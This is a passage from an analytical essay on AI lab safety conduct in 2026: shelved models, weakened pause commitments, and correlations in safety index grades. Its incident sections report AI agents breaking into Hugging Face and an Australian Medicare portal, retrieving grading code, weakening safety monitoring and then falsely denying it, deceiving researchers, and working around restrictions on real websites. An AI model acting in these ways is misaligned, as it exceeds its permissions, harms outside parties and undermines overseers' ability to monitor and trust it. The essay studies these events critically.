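OpenAI wrote that the slowdown brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it has not said how much money it lost. Some smaller training runs were still on hold in September. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covered. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) likened this to giving up a fifth of a whole computing cluster, which overstates the amount, because OpenAI did not monitor everything the cluster did. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI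 Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources to safety.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

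Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence makes an agent useful, but it can also lead the agent to work around a restriction. OpenAI therefore gave up some of the persistence it was trying to sell.

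After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI promised that a model's bad behaviour could block its launch. Seventeen months later, it blocked a launch for that reason. This is some evidence that a lab can learn from a small failure, but the break-in at Hugging Face may have influenced that decision more, since it was recent, embarrassing and involved the same kind of misbehaviour.

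The decision was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it looks. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI soon had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in mid-November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

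The announcement was also well timed, coming the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before they continue training it. A company that had just shelved a model could make that argument more credibly. None of this proves that OpenAI shelved the model for show, but a lab that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

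In November, OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If it continues to delay models when it has spare computing power and a rival is ahead, the commercial explanation for the delays will become less plausible.

### Weaker promises to pause

While labs were strengthening some of their safeguards, they were also weakening their promises to pause. The best-known example is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger threshold. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but security strong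 enough to stop the most capable state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. The least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

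A simple example shows when this argument works. Suppose a careful lab and a careless one each have half the customers, and each lab's risk rises in proportion to its customers. Over a year, use of the careful lab's models carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and use of the careless lab's models a 3 percent risk, or about 4 percent in total. If the careful lab stops and all its customers switch to the careless one, the careless lab's risk doubles to 6 percent, so the pause does harm. If only a fifth of them switch, the careless lab's risk rises to 3.6 percent, so the pause helps. The pause increases the total risk only if more than a third of the careful lab's customers switch.

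Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how many customers, researchers and investors would move to a rival, and on how much less careful that rival is. If the two labs in the example were equally careful, a lone pause could not raise the total risk. Every lab has a reason to think itself more careful than its competitors, so outsiders should not leave this judgement to the lab.

A pause might also change what other people do. Williams and Freund point out that pausing would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem. In the example, even if every customer switched, a pause would lower the expected risk if it had more than a one-in-three chance of leading a government to stop both labs. A lab that reports a high risk but defends the launch is unlikely to have that effect.

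Williams and Freund also argue that if being careful alone puts a lab at too great a disadvantage, as Anthropic contends, then Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind every lab. They would have liked it to make more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

They nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause. The clause originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, but the second version of the policy widened it to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. The promise to pause also gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They think it is better for the company to be honest about such limits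 than to retain a promise it will not fulfil.

This is a fair defence of the new policy, but it is bad news for anyone who relied on the old one. Many people had taken the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic says the situation that would justify breaking the promise "has not yet arisen", which means it dropped the commitment before anyone could see whether it would honour it. Forecasters should be just as cautious about a lab's other promises on dangerous models, since the lab can usually rewrite them just before they become hard to keep.

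The same revision removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, for models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

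This resembles NASA's gradual acceptance of O-ring damage, though Anthropic was more open about its uncertainty. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the policy did not require one. Anthropic gave up a limit on its own conduct, but its new policy commits it to publishing a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over every competitor and needs the time to show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when all its close competitors have strong protections that it does not yet match. The policy does not require a delay in a close race with a careless rival. If Anthropic relies heavily on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent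 body that helps govern the company, must both approve. An April update clarified that Anthropic, like any company, remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some protections may also depend on whether other labs adopt them.

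The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, but Anthropic's own documents support the finding about Anthropic. The institute also ranked the four labs highest. Only labs that promised to pause can break that promise, so counting broken promises would penalise the labs that had promised the most.

### Agents that broke into other systems

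Frameworks usually address harm that a model could do, but in 2026 several models did real but limited damage before release or during testing. These incidents show how labs respond when a safeguard fails.

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed a test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

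OpenAI had monitoring that might have caught this. It said it had concentrated that monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous and had not covered all training and testing in which models used tools. Its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, so customers' agents had protections that OpenAI's own experimental agents lacked. As with the missing sycophancy test, OpenAI could have run a check that already existed.

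OpenAI made thorough repairs after the incident. It immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also introduced stronger isolation. Under a new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. California sued the company that month, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

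OpenAI was slower to disclose an earlier incident. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune.

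OpenAI issued its warning about Astra the day after it reached its conclusion, but it was slower to disclose the Medicare breach. The Astra warning concerned a danger that OpenAI was still preventing, while the Medicare breach had already affected someone else. The warning also indirectly announced that OpenAI had built a very capable model. The company's candour about Astra would therefore have been a poor guide to how quickly it would disclose the breach. The slower case may be more relevant to a forecast, because other people can protect themselves from a dangerous model only if they hear about it in time.

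The repairs also left some problems unsolved. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said publicly that it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported. The admission was candid and also worrying, because OpenAI had just spent months strengthening that monitoring.

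On 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the tests less realistic, so Anthropic accepted learning less about its models for the sake of safety.

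In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, and a lab that reserves its closest monitoring for its most capable models could easily miss an incident like this.

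Anthropic may also have acted late. eWeek reported in August that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations' systems during tests. If Anthropic suspended live access only when it published its October report, it had known of the problem for at least seven weeks by then. But the suspension covered every internal evaluation, not just the ones that had gone wrong.

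As with nuclear plants, the number of reported incidents is a poor way to compare labs, because it partly reflects how openly they report. Better evidence of a lab's conduct includes how long it took to notice an incident, how soon it warned those affected, and whether the same failure happened again.

### Insiders who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, was speaking for himself when he put the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, but he judged current models to be low-risk. His answer does not rebut much of Coxon's complaint, because if the risk is that high, it matters a great deal whether the lab is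 careful before its models become more dangerous.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports.

Robinson's judgement matters especially because the public relies on those safety reports, and Robinson, who led the work, would have known what went into them. But OpenAI had some basis for its reply, having shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier. Both could be right if a lab with a poor culture can still make a good decision under pressure. As with Adler and Brundage, though, two departures are weak evidence of what the colleagues who stayed think.

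### Which restraint was voluntary?

A lab can hold back a model out of caution, because its own framework requires it, because a government orders it to, or because a launch would be unprofitable. Only the first two reasons help much in predicting how the lab would act if it were free to launch.

| Decision | Did the lab's framework require it? | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections, May 2025 | Yes, for a model with that ability; Anthropic acted before it was sure | The protections allowed it to launch |
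| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | No | Publicity |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5, June 2026 | No | US government order |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026 | Yes | The break-in; political pressure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It cited its own safety bar, not a danger threshold | Recent launches; scarce computing power; political pressure |
| Anthropic ends live internet access in tests, October 2026 | No | Incidents on government websites |

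The suspension of Fable 5 is the easiest case to set aside. It resulted from the US government's export-control order, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have stopped by itself.

OpenAI's decisions in August and September are harder to classify because no order forced it to stop, but it was acting after a public scandal. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported the slowdown alongside a threat by Senator Bernie Sanders to take action in the Senate. A company in that position might slow down to avoid a law. That would still count as restraint, but it would last only as long as the threat of a law.

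Anthropic's first two decisions came before any comparable scandal. Its decision to keep Mythos from the public comes closest to what an outsider would want to see, which is a lab giving up revenue when neither its framework nor the government requires it. One such decision is stronger evidence than any number of endorsements of a joint pause. But Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed, because that year it also weakened its promise to pause and was unwilling to bind itself to withhold models in future.

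### How far these cases are from catastrophe

None of these decisions put a lab's survival at risk. The known delays lasted weeks or months, and OpenAI still had one of the leading models afterward. Astra was delayed by 27 days, less than a third of the three-month delay that would have cost a lab $200 billion in the earlier example of two competing labs. A lab that accepts a month's delay may still refuse one that lasts a year or has no clear end.

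The labs also found ways to reduce the danger. Anthropic could build filters, and OpenAI could isolate its agents and train a better-behaved model. It would be harder for a lab that did not know how to make its model safer, because it would have to leave the model unused for as long as the problem lasted while competitors tried to build their own. OpenAI came closest to this with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a successor ready within two months.

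The harms that occurred were limited and recoverable. Hugging Face and Medicare could repair their systems, and the police could discard a false tip. A catastrophe might leave nothing to repair, so a good decision made before anything goes wrong is better evidence of how a lab would act when catastrophe is possible than a good repair afterward.

In all these cases, the lab also mostly judged the danger itself. It ran or commissioned the tests, decided whether the model had crossed a threshold, and chose which safeguards were sufficient. This works fairly well when a model's dangerous abilities are visible. But Astra's skill at evading monitors suggests that a later model could appear to be below a threshold it had already crossed. Even a lab that meant to keep every promise would then not know that it was time to stop.

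## Do labs that handle present harms better also prepare better for catastrophe?

Most known cases of labs responding to their own dangerous models come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two labs are too few to show whether labs that handle present harms better generally prepare better for catastrophe, so an outsider needs scores for more labs on both. The best available source is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which seven reviewers, mostly academics, graded nine labs in six domains using evidence on 37 indicators.

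Three of the domains are especially relevant. Current Harms covers how models perform on safety tests and how labs protect users' data and respond to incidents. Safety Frameworks covers labs' published policies on dangerous capabilities. Existential Safety covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Lab | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
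|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

### Three leaders and the rest

The nine labs' grades for Current Harms and Safety Frameworks have a correlation of 0.70. The calculation uses the institute's grading scale, which gives 2.7 points for a B-, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C, 1.7 for a C-, 1.3 for a D+, 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The labs average 1.28 points for Current Harms and 1.23 for Safety Frameworks. Multiplying each lab's differences from the two averages and adding the nine products gives 5.28. The highest possible total with grades this spread out is 7.56, and 5.28 divided by 7.56 is 0.70.

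The correlation of 0.70 comes mainly from the gap between three labs that do fairly well in both domains (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and six that mostly do badly. Without those three, it falls to 0.12. Among the other six, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the best grades for Current Harms but have published no safety framework, while Meta has a much worse grade for Current Harms and the best one for its framework. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that labs keep the same order at low and high stakes.

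With so few labs, neither figure is precise. If the nine labs were a random sample from a much larger group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true correlation would run from 0.06 to 0.93. For the six labs it would run from −0.77 to 0.85, so there could be a strong relationship in either direction.

The correlation between Current Harms and Existential Safety is slightly higher, at 0.75, but it can show only that the three leaders did better than the rest in both domains. Six labs got the same grade for Existential Safety, an F, although their grades for Current Harms range from F to C-.

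Money could explain the leaders' advantage. A lab that can afford a large safety staff can both improve its chatbot's behaviour and write a detailed framework, even if its executives are no more willing than others to give up revenue. National rules matter too. The reviewers attributed the grades of the Chinese labs without frameworks largely to Chinese regulation, not to the labs' own leadership on safety. Differences that come from money or law are still useful for forecasting, but they will probably shrink if the money runs out or the law changes.

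Because the reviewers graded against fixed standards, the index also has some bearing on the success claim, about labs with good records. Anthropic has the best grade for Current Harms but only a D+ for Existential Safety. The grades don't support the failure claim, about labs with bad records. Both labs with an F for Current Harms also got an F for Existential Safety, but so did four labs with better grades for Current Harms.

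### What the grades measure

The same panel graded every domain, so a reviewer's general opinion of a lab could have influenced several of its grades. If half the variation in each domain's grades came from that opinion and the other half from unrelated facts, grades in the two domains would have a correlation of about 0.5, even if handling present harms well had no connection with preparing well for catastrophe. Not every reviewer graded every domain, which should reduce the problem, but outsiders can't check by how much because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

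The grade for Current Harms is also an imperfect measure of how a lab handles harm. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, which are standardized tests for models. Three more cover watermarks on AI-made content, user privacy, and whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Only one covers how the lab responded to serious incidents. The last, added in 2026, covers military use, which is not a low-stakes harm because it can involve mass deaths. The institute lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator counts, and it quotes one who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

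A lab can score well on benchmarks because its model behaves well, even if the lab responds badly when something goes wrong. For example, reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results better than they had expected, but those results are poor evidence of whether its managers would listen to a worried employee. Some benchmarks also test whether a model refuses to help with serious crimes, so part of the correlation may come from counting similar safeguards in both domains.

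The other grade in the comparison, Safety Frameworks, is based on documents. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, even though the company weakened its promise to pause in between. The reviewers criticised that change but judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. A detailed policy is useful preparation, but it doesn't show that a lab will stop when following the policy becomes expensive.

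Risk Assessment, another of the six domains, reflects conduct more directly because it covers tests that labs have carried out, such as those for dangerous capabilities. Its correlation with Current Harms is 0.60 across the nine labs but −0.33 without the three leaders. It turns negative because Meta and xAI had done some testing that reviewers could assess, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had shown them almost none.

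In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI ran a test that did not depend on the panel's opinions. It tried to get four labs' models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, but that FAR.AI broke Google's and xAI's for under $300 each. For Current Harms, the panel had given Google DeepMind the same grade as OpenAI, and xAI an F. The panel's grades would therefore have helped an observer predict xAI's failure but not Google's.

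### Did earlier grades foretell later ones?

Because the question is about prediction, a better test is whether a lab's grade for present harms predicted how its preparation changed afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's index has had four editions, beginning with *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). The correlation between grades for Current Harms and Safety Frameworks was positive in every edition, but among the labs outside the top three it changed sign.

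| Edition | Labs graded | Correlation, all labs | Correlation without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 0.88 | None (all three had an F for frameworks) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 0.48 | −0.58 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Grades for Current Harms did not reliably predict changes in the frameworks. Between the first two editions, labs with better Current Harms grades tended to improve their frameworks slightly less than other labs did (a correlation of −0.40). Over the next two intervals, they tended to improve them slightly more (0.32 and 0.30). For the six labs in both the first and latest editions, the correlation between the 2024 Current Harms grade and the change in the framework grade by 2026 is 0.10.

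Among those six labs, the 2024 framework grade predicted the 2026 framework grade better than the 2024 Current Harms grade did (correlations of 0.89 and 0.67). The records of nuclear plants showed a similar pattern. With only six labs, the difference is weak evidence, but it suggests that a lab's earlier preparation for catastrophe is a better guide to its later preparation than its handling of present harms.

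OpenAI's grades for present harms and for catastrophe preparation moved in opposite directions in 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI had a B for Current Harms, the highest grade of any lab. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), that grade fell to C-. Over the same five months, its grades rose from C to B for Risk Assessment, from C to C+ for Safety Frameworks and from F to D for Existential Safety. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, attributes much of the general decline in Current Harms scores to incidents involving ChatGPT. Reviewers also urged OpenAI to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims". That advice concerned OpenAI's own behaviour, so the lower grade reflected more than bad luck. Even so, it did not predict worse preparation for catastrophe, at least by the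 index's measure.

Meta's grades diverged too. Between December 2025 and July 2026, its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D- and its framework grade rose from D+ to C-, as legal deadlines approached.

xAI seems to fit the track-record inference better. It received an F for Current Harms in December 2025, and by July 2026 its grades had fallen in all four of the other domains where they were not already an F. But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek fell further than xAI in Risk Assessment, although each had started with a better grade for Current Harms. xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about it. Refusing to answer is a form of conduct, though it makes it harder to tell whether xAI's safety work got worse or just less visible.

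The institute also changed its measurements between editions. It used 42 indicators in 2024, 33 in July 2025, 35 that December and 37 in 2026, and some reviewers left while others joined. Between July and December 2025, it removed two tests of how well models resist attacks from the Current Harms indicators. Some of the changes in grades may therefore be due to the institute's methods or reviewers rather than anything the labs did.

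### Promises to the White House

A study with more companies and a different method found a weaker relationship. Sixteen companies promised the White House in 2023 and 2024 to take certain precautions with AI. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent.

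Two of the promises concern present harms. One is to label AI-made sound and images. Fourteen of the sixteen companies scored 100 percent for this, many only because they made no models that produce sound or images. These scores vary too little to help predict anything.

The other promise is to do research on risks to society. It has four indicators: protecting children, advancing privacy, advancing AI safety research and giving authority to the teams that deal with misuse. Across the sixteen companies, scores for this promise have a correlation of 0.26 with scores for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Salesforce, for example, scored 75 percent for research on societal risks and 0 percent for red-teaming, while Anthropic scored 50 percent and 100 percent.

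Even the 0.26 correlation may overstate the link, because AI safety research can be preparation for catastrophe as well as a response to present harms. If one counts only privacy and child protection, the correlation with red-teaming drops to 0.06.

The six highest-scoring companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI. Among these six, the correlation between scores for research on societal risks and for red-teaming is −0.35. But four of them have the same score for societal risks, so the negative correlation depends entirely on Anthropic and Google. As in the index, it is easier to distinguish leading developers from other companies than to rank the leaders.

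The security of model weights gives slightly more support to the idea that labs that handle present harms better also prepare better for catastrophe. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Companies' scores for research on societal risks have a correlation of either 0.49 or 0.36 with their scores for weight security, depending on which of the study's two scores for Palantir, a data-analysis company, is used. The text gives Palantir 0 percent for weight security, but a table gives it 100 percent. This discrepancy also explains why the study reports an average of 17 percent for the promise to secure weights in one place and 23 percent in another.

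A company's score depends on what it publishes as well as what it does. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for good steps even if the company did something else that undermined them. Meta's point for protecting children is therefore weak evidence of how it treats them. Meta got the point because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

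The scores are also rough. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76 percent of the time, then settled the rest with their co-authors. Random scoring errors tend to make a correlation look weaker than it is. If only half the variation in each score reflected real differences between companies, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.25, close to the observed 0.26. Differences in how much companies publish would make the correlation look stronger, since a company that publishes a lot would score well on everything. The low correlations are therefore a reason not to rely on the inference, but they don't refute it.

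### Better data

A study would need about 29 labs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between how labs handle present harms and how they prepare for catastrophe. Far fewer companies build the most capable models, so researchers will learn more by comparing many decisions at each lab than by grading each lab once, though decisions by the same executives are not fully independent.

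The decisions should cover both present harms and dangerous models. For present harms, a researcher could record how long a lab took to repair a fault after learning of it, and whether managers overruled a warning from their own staff. For dangerous models, the researcher could record whether the lab delayed a launch after an alarming test, and how soon it warned people outside the lab. Different raters should judge the two sets, if possible without knowing which lab they are judging. This would keep a lab's good reputation in one area from raising its score in the other.

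Outside tests could supply some of the evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index covers self-harm, child safety, and chemical and biological weapons, so separate scores for each would show whether models that handle self-harm and child safety well also handle weapons requests well. It leaves out sycophancy and manipulation for now, and it measures models' replies rather than labs' decisions.

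The most useful addition would be for researchers to register forecasts before a lab's model reaches a danger threshold. The July 2026 grades used evidence up to 3 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The grades could have served as a forecast, but nobody had stated what a C for Current Harms implied about either event, so it is easy to claim afterwards that the grade was right. A registered forecast would give a probability for a specific act, such as a lab delaying a launch by at least a month if its model fails a named safety test.

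Suppose labs with good records face four such launches and delay three, while labs with bad records face four and delay one. One forecaster ignores track records and gives every launch a 50 percent chance of delay. Another gives a 70 percent chance to labs with good records and 30 percent to labs with bad ones. Researchers can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, counting a delay as 1 and no delay as 0. The average score is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.19 for the second. Lower is better, so the records helped, though eight launches would be too few to rule out luck.

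Someone would also have to see the decisions that labs don't announce, such as postponing a launch. External auditors could do this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them. If auditors kept a dated record of every alarming test result and what the lab did next, and could publish it or share it with researchers, it would provide the outcomes needed to check such forecasts.
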